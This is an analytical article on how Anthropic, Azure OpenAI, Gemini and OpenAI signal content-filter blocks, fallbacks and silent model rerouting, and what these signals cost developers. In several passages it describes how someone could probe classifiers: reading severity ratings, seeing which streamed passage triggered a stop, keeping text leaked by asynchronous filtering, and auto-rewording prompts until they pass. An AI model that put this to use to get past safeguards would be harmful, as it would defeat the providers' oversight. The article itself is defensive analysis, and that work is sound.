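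A refusal can also arrive after part of the answer has appeared on the screen. Anthropic tells developers who aren't using fallback to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it. If they are using fallback, the result depends on whether the application streams responses.

In a stream, the API closes the unfinished passage and inserts the fallback block, and the substitute model continues from the existing text. The engineer may read a description that Fable 5 began and Opus 4.8 finished. The start of the stream names Fable 5 as the model, so the application has to get Opus 4.8's name from the fallback block or the usage record. If the application doesn't stream, the API leaves out the partial text and the substitute starts over, but the usage record still includes the abandoned attempt.

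An interrupted stream is riskier for an agent than for a reader, because the classifier may stop the first model partway through writing a tool call. Anthropic tells developers to drop the incomplete call before they send the conversation back. The program should also wait for the response to end before it installs anything.

### What one blocked request costs

In the documentation's fallback example, Fable 5 declines a request under "cyber" and Opus 4.8 answers it. The token counts below come from the usage record, and the charges are based on the prices in Anthropic's release notes.

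| Attempt | Input tokens | Output tokens | Charge under "cyber" | Charge if the category were "bio" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 declines | 535 | 0 | Nothing | 0.54 cents |
| Opus 4.8 answers | 412 | 264 | 0.87 cents | 0.87 cents |

Anthropic doesn't charge for a "cyber" refusal that arrives before any output, so the developer pays only for the Opus 4.8 attempt. If the refusal were labeled "bio" instead, the developer would also pay for the 535 tokens sent to Fable 5, which would raise the bill by 62 percent. The totals at the top of the response cover only the attempt that produced the answer, so anyone estimating costs from them would miss the Fable 5 charge.

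If a classifier intervenes after output has begun, Anthropic charges for the input, whatever the first model had written, and the substitute model's answer, regardless of the category.

Switching models during a long conversation also adds a cost. Anthropic can keep a processed copy of the beginning of a conversation, called a prompt cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but each model needs its own. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens on Opus 4.8, building the cache costs about 63 cents, and reading an existing one costs 5 cents. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund of the difference. Server-side fallback applies the refund automatically. Developers who write their own retry must return a token from the refusal within five minutes to receive it. The refund doesn't cover the charge for the refusal itself.

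### Charging people for being blocked

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped billing for refusals that arrived before any output. On 24 September it resumed billing for those in three categories, "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction". It says the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale, and it chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them.

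Someone trying to evade the classifier learns little from an early refusal beyond the policy area. They probably learn more from a refusal partway through a streamed answer, because they can see roughly which passage triggered it. If refusals are free, they can collect this information by trying thousands of variations. Charging for refusals may also discourage distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model, since this typically takes a very large number of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes only one misuse case involving a model in the Fable or Mythos class, and that case was illicit distillation.

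But the deterrent is weak for short prompts. Ten thousand refused requests as long as the one in the example would cost about $54 on Fable 5, which a serious attacker could easily afford. The charge becomes a real obstacle only with very long prompts or millions of attempts.

Anthropic has other ways to slow an attacker down. In June, a refusal before any output didn't count against a customer's rate limits, according to Anthropic's documentation from that month, but now it does in every category. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also lets the company throttle or suspend accounts it suspects of violations. The charge adds a modest cost on top of these measures.

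A wrongly blocked user may pay more per refusal than an attacker, because legitimate agents often send long histories. If an agent sent Fable 5 an uncached history of 200,000 tokens, its user would owe $2 for each early refusal in a billed category. One turn can produce several refusals if subagents are also running.

Whether this is fair depends on how often the three classifiers are wrong, and Anthropic gives no error rates with its billing rules. In June, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. The rates may well have fallen since then, as Anthropic described work on Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, before it resumed billing.

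Anthropic's developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives, but the rate among biologists could still be high because they make up a small share of the company's users. The company says that Fable 5's safeguards cover a large fraction of dual-use biology queries, and it advises against using the model for professional biology research. When a drug designer's legitimate question is dual-use and triggers the classifier, the classifier is working as Anthropic intended. If the company counts such blocks as correct, its false-positive measurements leave out some of the people the blocks are most likely to hinder.

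Developers can also trigger "reasoning_extraction" by accident. Anthropic says common causes include requesting a "reasoning" field in the output or requiring the model to fill in a scratchpad section before answering. Programmers have long used both to get better answers. An old template with such a field could incur a charge every time it runs, until someone notices the category and removes the field.

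Exempting "cyber" is sensible because Anthropic expects high rates of fallback for routine security work on Fable 5. The utility's engineer would pay nothing for the mistaken block. For the billed categories, Anthropic could waive the charge for each customer's first few refusals each month. This would spare most people who are blocked occasionally and still charge those who send thousands of variations. However, an attacker could spread the requests over many accounts.

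### What users see, and what they can do next

By default, Anthropic's own apps switch to a less capable model when a safeguard blocks a message. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with the less capable model until the user selects the original again. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a block pauses the conversation. They can then edit the message and try again, or send it unchanged to another model.

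The utility's engineer gets these notices only if the developer of the monitoring tool builds them. The API marks the fallback, but if a program prints the text and ignores the marker, its users aren't told that the fallback happened.

*Rephrasing* works better if the user edits the blocked message than if they add a new one, because the classifiers also check the earlier conversation. For the same reason, Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the blocked turn before continuing. Its sample program for streaming refusals deletes the entire history instead. An agent that copied this would lose everything it had learned about the infection, so removing the one turn or using fallback would be better. The category is little help with rewording, because "cyber" doesn't identify which words triggered the refusal.

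The main remedy for a "reasoning_extraction" refusal is to reword the request. The developer can ask for a short explanation of the answer, or read the summary of the model's reasoning that the API provides separately. If its classifier still blocks the request, Anthropic advises contacting support with the request ID.

Trying *another model* is the quickest option for most other refusals, and Anthropic says it usually works. The engineer, who needs only a description of known malware, may well get it from Opus 4.8 in time to write the rule that night. This option helps less for someone who chose Fable 5 because weaker models had failed at the task.

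*Reporting the mistake* is slower. Users of the apps can press "Send feedback", and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. A report may prevent future false positives, but it doesn't get the engineer the blocked answer.

*Verified access* deals with the cause, but an organisation has to arrange it in advance. Security teams with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and life sciences organisations have a programme of their own. The programmes don't cover every model. According to Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 is not available in the cyber programme, but organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through the programme can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. Since 9 November 2026, verified organisations have also been able to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2. A water utility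 could reasonably apply before it has an infection to investigate. A biologist working alone has fewer options, since the life sciences programme is for organisations.

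## Azure OpenAI and Gemini: errors, empty answers and cut-off text

Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, returns an error if its filter flags the question, but a successful response if the filter flags the answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that rate questions and answers as "safe", "low", "medium" or "high" for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Optional classifiers look for jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules) and for known material such as song lyrics.

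When a prompt rates too high, the call fails with HTTP status 400, the web's code for a bad request. An earlier edition of the documentation, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, includes the full error, shortened here:

```json
{
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter",
    "status": 400,
    "innererror": {
      "code": "ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation",
      "content_filter_result": {
        "sexual": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"},
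        "violence": {"filtered": true, "severity": "medium"}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The inner code was still in use in June 2026, when dw-eastwind (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that Azure had blocked a routine search for industrial safety equipment.

A program can recognise "content_filter" without interpreting prose, and the ratings help a developer spot a mistake. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reports that the filter labelled a French sentence about formal and informal address "Sexual (medium)". The label makes the error obvious and shows which setting to loosen, since customers can choose a threshold for each category. But Azure has no category for malware, so if it blocked the utility engineer's question, the reason would have to appear under another heading, perhaps as a suspected jailbreak.

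The ratings also help someone trying to evade the filter, who can see when rewording a prompt lowers its rating from "high" to "medium". The ratings are coarse, but they reveal more than the category alone would.

The accompanying message is less useful. It begins "The response was filtered", although the model has not yet written a response. ShwetaI (2025), a Microsoft employee, called the message cryptic in *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades*, after moving an application to a newer model and finding that the endpoint now returned this error.

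When the filter flags the answer, Azure returns HTTP 200 with the finish reason "content_filter". The content is normally empty, although part of a long answer may come back. This approach makes the most sense when a developer requests several answers at once, because an error for the whole call would discard any that passed the filter. In one of Microsoft's examples, the filter stops one of two answers and lets the other through.

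Developers who write code for one signal can still miss the other. In *We noticed this issue happening a couple of time*, a developer had written code for the 400 errors and was surprised when some filtered responses arrived with a different status and a very different structure. The developer suspected a fault in Helicone, a tool between the program and Azure. But the structure matches what Microsoft documents for a blocked answer, so there may have been no fault.

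Azure also signals when a safeguard has not acted. If the filter is down or too slow, the service returns the answer unfiltered, with HTTP 200 and a normal finish reason. The only sign is an error entry among the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry. Auditors would also need it in the logs to tell answers that passed the filter from those that never went through it.

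### Flagging text the user has already read

By default, Azure holds back streamed text until the filter has checked it, then releases it in chunks. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, which sends each word as soon as the model writes it and runs the checks in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, the stream ends with the finish reason "content_filter", but this signal can arrive about 1,000 characters late. By then the user may have read a long paragraph of the material the filter was supposed to stop.

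Microsoft leaves removal of the text to the application. The stream includes messages that give the filter's result for a range of characters, which the program can use to find what to delete. The character positions start at the beginning of the prompt, so a developer who counts from the start of the answer will delete the wrong passage.

One of Microsoft's samples shows how easily a program can approve text too early. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model starts to supply them. The first result rates characters 65 to 1,056 "safe" for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but a second result then blocks the same characters as protected text. Programs can avoid this mistake by using the "check_offset" field, which marks the point up to which every check has finished and stays at 65 throughout the sample.

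In another sample, the whole answer passes, and the last verdict arrives after the message with the finish reason "stop". A program should therefore keep reading until the stream closes, or it may miss a verdict on the final sentences.

Microsoft suggests the faster mode for internal development tools and creative writing, and the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The faster mode is a poor choice for most agents because a program can remove flagged text from a screen but can't always undo an action based on it. For example, the utility's agent might install a detection rule based on text that the filter flags a second later. The agent could wait for "check_offset" to catch up before acting, but that would take away most of the time saved.

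Deletion also happens only if whoever runs the application cooperates. Someone who opens an Azure account to extract harmful text can keep the 1,000 characters.

### Gemini's older and newer interfaces

Google documents two ways for Gemini to report a block. In the older one, described in *Safety and content filters*, a blocked prompt produces a response with a "blockReason", such as "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", which usually means child sexual abuse material. A blocked answer has a finish reason, such as "SAFETY", "SPII" for sensitive personal information, or "RECITATION" for text that may repeat a source. The filter clears the answer's content, so a Python program that asks for the text gets `None`.

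This design can reveal a lot about the filter, and very precise scores make probing easy. Google's sample of an answer blocked as dangerous content gives the probability of harm as 0.95422274 and its severity as 0.43398145, although the accompanying explanation describes scores rounded to one decimal place.

The scores are less of a risk than they look, because they come from filters that the developer controls. Google leaves these filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and a developer has no reason to probe a filter that a setting can turn off. The scores become a risk if the application shows them to its users. For a prompt stopped by a filter that customers can't adjust, Google's sample gives only the reason. This split is sensible because the details go to the person who sets the threshold.

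The newer Interactions API returns an error for every block. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the call fails with HTTP 400 whether a safety filter stops the input or the answer, and the response leaves out the blocked text. The error code "safety" covers both cases, while "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" apply only to inputs.

This error is clearly better than an empty response because a program can hardly mistake it for an answer. But Google's sample error no longer names the category of harm, so a developer with several filters switched on can't tell which one to loosen. The developer can also no longer tell whether the filter stopped the question or the answer, since "safety" could refer to either. The difference matters because models vary their answers, so repeating the same question may well work if the filter stopped the answer but probably won't if it stopped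 the question. The sample message also asks the user to modify the input, which is odd advice when the model wrote the offending text.

Google returns status 400 for malformed requests, unknown parameters and disabled billing as well as for blocks, so a program must read the error code to identify a block. Google's reference list has eleven codes for blocked generation, including "language" for an unsupported language, which is not a safety matter, and "content_blocked" for an unspecified policy reason. The list omits "jailbreak", which appears on the page about safety settings, so a program that recognised only the listed codes would treat a suspected jailbreak as an unknown error.

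In a streamed response, the error arrives as an event among the pieces of text. For a background job, the API sets the job's status to "failed" and puts the code in a list of errors.

People can misunderstand even a clear error message. In *Unable to Access Gemini Omni Flash Preview Using Gemini API Key*, a developer reported a problem with access to the model, although the error message cited sensitive words in the prompt, suggested rephrasing it and linked to a feedback page.

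### When the signal is missing or wrong

In forum posts, developers describe signals that fail in undocumented ways. The posts seldom establish a cause, and some of these failures may have been unrelated to a safeguard.

Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, reported that streamed answers from GPT-4 on Azure broke off early with the finish reason "stop", which for the user was the same as silent truncation. This began when Eley added a custom filter in asynchronous mode and ended when Eley switched to the default mode. It also seemed to happen only when the model was connected to Eley's own search index. The filter's streaming mode was probably involved, but the filter may not have flagged anything, since a bug in how that mode worked with the search connection would have the same effect.

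Haojia_Gu, in *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, described responses that were marked as successful and had the finish reason "STOP" but contained no text. Gemini had used about 1,500 tokens, all for reasoning. Another developer had the same problem when asking Gemini to transcribe a herbarium sheet. The request worked on some attempts and failed on others. A reply recommended turning the safety filters down.

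That diagnosis is doubtful because Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default on these models. The token counts would fit equally well if the model had finished reasoning and never written an answer. An ambiguous signal like this can lead developers to weaken a safeguard to fix an unrelated bug.

A coding error can also be reported as a safety intervention. *Object generation failed with OpenAI*, a help page for AI SDK, a library that connects programs to AI models, describes a schema fault that produces the finish reason "content-filter". The developer's schema marks a field as optional with `.optional()`, which OpenAI's structured output does not support, and the solution is to replace it with `.nullable()`. A developer who trusted the finish reason might instead spend hours rewording the example's harmless prompt, "Generate a user profile", and an auditor who counted finish reasons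 would record a safety intervention that never happened.

A label may be correct but not show what triggered the filter. Hastings (2026), in *Frequent Instability Across all LLM Models*, found that Azure's filter often stopped reviews of ordinary source code. The error Hastings posted had the status 422 and the reason "content_filter". A Microsoft moderator advised looking up the category in the API response, but the posted error contained none. The error's wording refers to "the provider", which suggests that a gateway between Hastings's program and Azure had turned a successful response into an error and dropped the details.

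The original response may not explain an empty answer either. In *Should Content property ever come back null with FinishReason=ChatFilter*, pamims inspected the raw data behind an empty answer marked as filtered and found that no filter had registered a violation.

Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reports sending GPT-4.1 the single word *dorayaki*, the name of a Japanese sweet, with all the content filters switched off. When the first part of the word was in hiragana, the model returned "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" with the status "incomplete". When that part was in katakana, another Japanese script, the response completed normally. A Microsoft moderator thought the model itself had probably refused, but a model's own refusal is ordinary text and normally counts as a completed answer. Because this response was worded as a refusal but marked "incomplete", a program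 could not reliably classify it as a refusal or an interruption.

### What a careless program does next

Suppose the developer of the utility's agent has dealt with plenty of overloaded servers and never with a content filter. The program might look like this:

```python
while True:
    try:
        response = ask_model(question)
        break
    except Exception:
        time.sleep(30)

save_description(response.choices[0].message.content)
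```

It handles an outage well, because it waits and tries again. A safety intervention leads to one of several other outcomes:

| What the API returns | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Azure blocks the prompt: status 400 | Repeats the same question every 30 seconds |
| Azure blocks the whole answer: status 200, no content | Saves an empty description, or crashes while trying |
| Azure stops a long answer partway: status 200, some text | Saves part of a description as if it were complete |
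| Azure's filter is down: status 200, full text and an error entry | Saves a description that no filter has checked |
| Gemini's newer interface blocks the answer: status 400 | Repeats the question until an answer happens to pass |

If the first block comes at 02:14, the program will have repeated its question almost 700 times by eight in the morning. Microsoft charges for evaluating each blocked prompt. The loop may also resemble an attack, and Azure's abuse detection can block a customer's entire resource. Such a block kept Le (2026), a developer, from deploying any model for days. Le's post doesn't connect the block to retries, but sending hundreds of flagged prompts a night is an unnecessary risk.

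The partial description is more dangerous than the loop, because the engineer would at least notice an agent that had been stuck all night.

A content filter can also stop a long job. In *o3-deep-research*, a developer's program started a research task on Azure and checked its status in a loop. After some time, the task ended with the status "incomplete" and a content filter as the reason. A program that waits only for "completed" would never stop checking.

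A safer version accepts an answer only when there is positive evidence that it is complete:

```python
def describe_malware(question):
    try:
        choice = ask_model(question).choices[0]
    except BadRequestError as error:
        if error.code == "content_filter":
            return leave_step_open("prompt blocked")
        raise
    if choice.finish_reason != "stop" or not choice.message.content:
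        return leave_step_open(choice.finish_reason)
    return save_description(choice.message.content)
```

The test is for "stop" because a test for "content_filter" would let through any new reason the provider introduced later. Testing for "stop" also catches empty answers like those Haojia_Gu described, but it would not catch Eley's shortened answers, which were marked "stop". To catch those, the agent would have to check the text itself, for example by confirming that it covers both how the malware survives a reboot and which addresses it contacts.

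A program's response to a block matters as much as recognising it. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes a telephone assistant that answers questions about vaccination from public health sources. It could answer "Are vaccines safe?", but "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" produced a 400 error and unexpectedly triggered the application's fallback procedure.

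A forum participant suggested that software should detect such questions and rewrite them in neutral clinical language before sending them to Azure. This might well get callers accurate answers, but a tool that automatically rewords prompts until they pass the filter would be just as useful to an attacker. The application could instead respond to the "content_filter" code here by reading out a prepared answer from a health authority, which would give the caller the facts without trying to get around the filter.

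### Error, refusal or result?

These differences reflect a disagreement about how to classify a block. Azure and Gemini's newer interface treat a blocked prompt as a client error. An API could instead present it as the server's refusal to carry out a valid request, or return it as a valid result, as Anthropic does with HTTP 200. The choice affects software that never reads the response body, such as general retry tools and dashboards that count errors.

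*4xx Client Error* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), part of the HTTP standard, reserves status codes in the 400s for cases in which the client "seems to have erred". The server should explain the error and indicate whether it is temporary or permanent. The description of client error fits an attacker's prompt well enough, but not the engineer's question, which contained no mistake. It is plainly wrong for a blocked answer, because the model wrote it.

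*Client error (400)* works reasonably well with retry tools. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* recommends waiting and trying again after errors such as 429, for too many requests, and 503, for an unavailable service. A tool that follows this advice will not resend a request that returned a 400. Blocks also show up on an ordinary error dashboard, but mixed with every other kind of bad request. In *Hitting opaque 400 "Invalid input received" / invalid_request*, a developer whose long Gemini chats were failing suspected an undocumented size limit but could not confirm it from the generic message.

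*Server refusal (403)* is a more accurate description of a blocked prompt. MDN's *403 Forbidden* explains that the server understood the request but refused to process it, and that the same request will fail again if the client repeats it unchanged. A sensible retry tool would therefore stop. The trouble is that developers associate 403 with permissions, so the engineer would probably start by checking the API key. Azure already uses 403 when it blocks a whole resource for suspected abuse, and a dashboard would combine that serious event with single blocked prompts. (HTTP has a separate code, 451, for legal restrictions.)

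*Valid result (200)* is a suitable status for a blocked answer because the service did process the request and retry tools won't resend it. But, as with Claude's refusals, the blocked answer won't show up on error dashboards.

If a developer submits 500 questions in one batch and a filter stops seven, no single status code can describe the outcome. RFC 9457, the error format by Nottingham and colleagues, has the same limitation. It recommends that an API with several different problems report the most relevant or urgent one, and it warns that a combined "batch" problem fits HTTP badly. Each item in a batch therefore needs its own field to record a block.

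Streams and background jobs need such a field too, so a provider has to put a policy code in the body whichever status it chooses. The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, similarly advises anyone who builds on HTTP to use general status codes such as 200, 400 and 500 when in doubt, and to put the finer details in the body. One reason is that proxies and other intermediate software often generate status codes themselves, which can mislead a client that relies on the number alone.

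Azure returns an error when the filter stops a prompt and a successful response when it filters an answer. This is a good compromise if the body carries a reliable code. A blocked prompt leaves no answer to deliver, and existing dashboards will pick up the error. When an answer is filtered, there may still be other answers or partial text to return. Azure uses the value "content_filter" in both cases, so programs can more easily treat them alike. Gemini's newer design is simpler, but its code doesn't show whether the question or the answer was blocked. A program needs that information most when deciding whether to retry.

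RFC 9457 could improve the error for a blocked prompt. An invented example for the utility might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "https://api.example.com/problems/safety-block",
  "title": "A safeguard blocked this request.",
  "status": 403,
  "detail": "The prompt was flagged under the cybersecurity policy.",
  "instance": "/blocks/7f3a",
  "stage": "input",
  "category": "cyber",
  "retry_unchanged": false
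}
```

The last three fields are extensions, which the format allows. The agent can use them to see which text the filter flagged, under which policy, and whether to repeat the request. The standard requires programs to ignore extensions they don't recognise, so a provider could add more later without breaking existing software. The "type" address should lead to a page that explains how to resolve the problem, where a provider could describe its appeal process and its programme for verified users.

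The standard also sets up a public registry of common problem types. It excludes types that are specific to one vendor, so AI providers would have to agree on a neutral definition of a safety block before registering one. With a shared type, the same code could recognise a blocked prompt from any provider, and a gateway like the one Hastings seems to have used could pass the error on without translating it. The format is less suitable for partial answers. Nottingham and colleagues say that when a response still delivers content, details about a problem often fit better in the application's own format, which in these APIs means the finish reason.

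## ChatGPT and Codex: switching to another model without a notice

Some safeguards still give the user a complete answer but switch the model that writes it. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT in September 2025 and in its coding agent, Codex, in February 2026. Both times, users worked out from technical data that the model had changed before they saw any notice. Claude's API marks such a switch in the response.

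### Sensitive messages in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate, according to *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

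This switch differs from the fallbacks in Claude's API because no classifier had blocked the message, and the new model could be more capable than the old one. A person in a crisis may well have got a better answer from the new model. But many people had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth, and a more cautious model felt worse to them.

The announcement described the plan, but nothing in the chat window showed users when the router had switched models. On 27 September, users found the switch in ChatGPT's telemetry, the technical data behind each answer. Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. In some, the field for the responding model contained "gpt-5-chat-safety", although the user had selected GPT-5.

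Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), confirming that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He described its trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. The router switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked".

That promise is of limited use because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. The router also chooses a model for each message, so the question "Which model are you?" may go to a different model from the one that wrote the answer the user is wondering about. The Decoder reported that prompts about the model's own persona or awareness could also trigger the router, so asking might itself cause a switch.

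Lex's exchanges suggest that friendly, harmless messages, far milder than OpenAI's example, could trigger the router. The selected model answered "Distil that last reply for me", but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was the tester's name for the chatbot.) Lex concluded that the router was policing emotional attachment, but this is a guess, since the second message added both praise and a name. We also can't tell from one tester's conversations how often the router switched models for other people.

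Subscribers objected that OpenAI had overridden a choice they had paid for. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the router off. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber wrote that OpenAI's support staff had attributed the switches to a safety routing test. The subscriber still suspected a bug, which is understandable when a product changes its behaviour without explanation.

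### Labels without reasons

In October, OpenAI changed where it sent sensitive parts of a conversation. If the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, those parts would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI (2025) said could help more quickly.

Some answers also carried labels. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reports seeing the message "GPT‑5 was used to respond to this message" while the menu still showed GPT-4o. By November 2025, according to The Decoder, users were complaining in a public question session on Reddit about answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". Some asked OpenAI to let paying customers disable the router.

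The labels were an improvement because users no longer had to search telemetry or question the chatbot to find out which model had answered, but they didn't give a reason for the switch. The complaints on Reddit came mostly from engaged, technically skilled users. The Decoder points out that most ChatGPT users never explore the different models, and that many don't know the difference between modes such as "standard" and "reasoning". A label such as "5.1 thinking mini" would probably mean little to them.

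OpenAI could reasonably tell users less when it switches models over distress than when it blocks a cybersecurity request. Someone who has just described a bereavement may not want a banner saying that software has classified the message as distress. OpenAI could avoid this with a neutral label that links to an explanation. Hiding the switch also has little security value, since a distressed person is usually not trying to get past a safeguard.

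### Codex switches to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 with what Fortune (2026) called unusually tight controls. The model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that OpenAI treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. An automated monitor checked users' prompts and the agent's tool calls and output. OpenAI disclosed in the model's safety report that it would route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced the company's verification programme, warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate developers and security professionals.

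Developers who had read these documents knew that a switch was possible, but Codex didn't yet notify them when one happened. On 12 February, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower since the morning and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging and posted the result in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The relevant fields were these:

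```json
{
  "status": "completed",
  "error": null,
  "model": "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11"
}
```

Everything except the last line describes a normal, successful response. The subscriber later reported that the switch had come back even after identity verification.

OpenAI had planned notices but had not finished them. A statement repeated in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* promised notifications in every version of Codex, with a link to the verification page. In *Codex — full documentation*, OpenAI wrote that the alpha (early test) version of its command-line program already displayed a message when it rerouted a request, and that other versions would follow "in the next few days".

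The full rollout is hard to date from this promise, because the promise still appeared in a copy of the documentation that recommended GPT-5.4, a later model. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide that draws on user reports from April 2026, describes a notice in both the command-line program and the app. Most users therefore probably started getting notices between mid-February and April.

The number of people affected is also unclear. OpenAI's documentation contains only a forecast that the measures would affect "a very small portion of traffic". That portion could still include a large share of the requests from people who work on security. Users discussing the episode attributed some of the flags to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed, but the documentation doesn't separate software faults from the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Neither source is enough to reliably estimate what share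 of the flags the bug caused.

A flag could affect much of a developer's work, because OpenAI initially applied many of these checks to whole accounts. Suppose the water utility's engineer used Codex to study the malware on Monday and to repair a billing program on Tuesday. If OpenAI had flagged the account because of Monday's questions, GPT-5.2 might also have written Tuesday's repairs. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

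### A log entry is not a notice

The model's name was in the logs all along, but that helps only users who have a reason to look there. In February, the subscriber first had to notice that the agent felt different. With a notice, users learn of the switch while they can still check the work, choose another tool or ask for access.

An agent running overnight needs the log entry more than the notice, because nobody is watching the screen. The utility's developer could compare the two model names automatically:

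```python
if not response["model"].startswith("gpt-5.3-codex"):
    alert_engineer("Another model answered")
```

The program has to compare the beginning of the name, since the full name may include a date. It would detect the switch but not whether a cybersecurity flag caused it, because the February log entry didn't include a reason.

Vaughan suggests checking for rerouting by sending Codex a trivial test command and reading the model's name in the output. This works if OpenAI has flagged the whole account. If OpenAI reroutes only individual requests, a harmless test will probably go to the usual model, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the earlier work went there too.

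Codex can export logs to a company's own monitoring system, but OpenAI leaves this feature off by default. One exported event records the model at the start of a conversation, so it doesn't show a later switch. According to Vaughan, Codex records the change of model in its rollout files, which store the session's history. An auditor would need those files, or the individual responses, to establish which model wrote a particular detection rule.

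A notice also matters for fairness between users. Skilled attackers can read logs as easily as the February subscriber did, so omitting the notice hides the change of model mainly from people who trust the product.

### Why reroute instead of refusing

OpenAI's main argument is that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A developer who asks Codex to find vulnerabilities in some code may want to fix or exploit them. The company says restrictions have historically created friction for people working in good faith, and it wants to reduce that friction while still hindering attackers.

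Rerouting fits this aim better than refusing. If OpenAI refused a suspicious request halfway through a long coding task, the developer could be left with a program that doesn't run. A substitute model lets the work continue. An attacker gets an answer too, but from a model that was already available, so the answer adds little to what the attacker could do before.

This argument depends on the substitute being clearly worse at attacks, and the evidence in OpenAI's safety report is mixed. In the company's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But the security firm Irregular found no such advantage on its own challenges:

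| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the older model with different software, which may explain part of the difference. Still, if the older model is about as good at these tasks, rerouting does little to hinder attackers, and it slows down and confuses honest developers.

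Even where rerouting is the right choice, the reasons for it don't justify hiding it. A notice doesn't interrupt the work. It tells an attacker that a request has crossed a line, but so would a refusal. It also tells the engineer that a detection rule needs another look, when the rule would otherwise appear to come from the best model available.

### Errors for API customers

If a customer's suspicious cybersecurity traffic in the API passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the more capable models and return the "cyber_policy" error. A program can recognise this code, stop work and alert someone, which it couldn't do in February, when the switch to another model was unmarked.

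However, the "cyber_policy" code can mean two things for customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts and answers. OpenAI also checks these customers' requests individually, so the code can mean that it blocked a single request, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer, or that it limited the customer's access after repeated flags. An agent that receives the code may therefore be unable to tell whether to skip one request or stop using the model for days. A second field giving the block's scope and end time would solve this without revealing how the classifier works.

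Who loses access depends on whether the developer uses `safety_identifier`, a setting that attaches a different identifier to each end user's requests. Suppose a company sells its monitoring agent to forty utilities and sends all their questions through one OpenAI account. If the company doesn't use identifiers, OpenAI could cut off all forty because of suspicious questions from one. Identifiers let OpenAI limit only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

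This arrangement handles false positives well because it keeps a mistake from affecting other users. An attacker who controls the application could invent a new identifier for every request, but OpenAI can still suspend the whole organisation.

OpenAI's appeal instructions refer to a seven-day period. A customer who believes the limit is a mistake and needs access sooner has to contact support.

### Waiting instead of switching

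With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced another approach for some requests about cybersecurity and biology. Codex showed a message that the request required "additional safety checks, which can take extra time". If the answer passed, it continued. Otherwise, the user saw "This content can't be shown".

While waiting, the user could choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promised that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control". This is a clear improvement on the February design because the user keeps the selected model by default and can decide whether to use a weaker one for a quicker answer.

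The notice still didn't show whether the delay came from the current request or from a large number of earlier requests that OpenAI's systems had classified as risky. If earlier requests were the cause, the checks could run on everything the account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, including requests unrelated to security. OpenAI gave no fixed duration because new activity could extend the period. It also planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and Codex, so an engineer's malware research in one could slow down answers to ordinary questions in the other.

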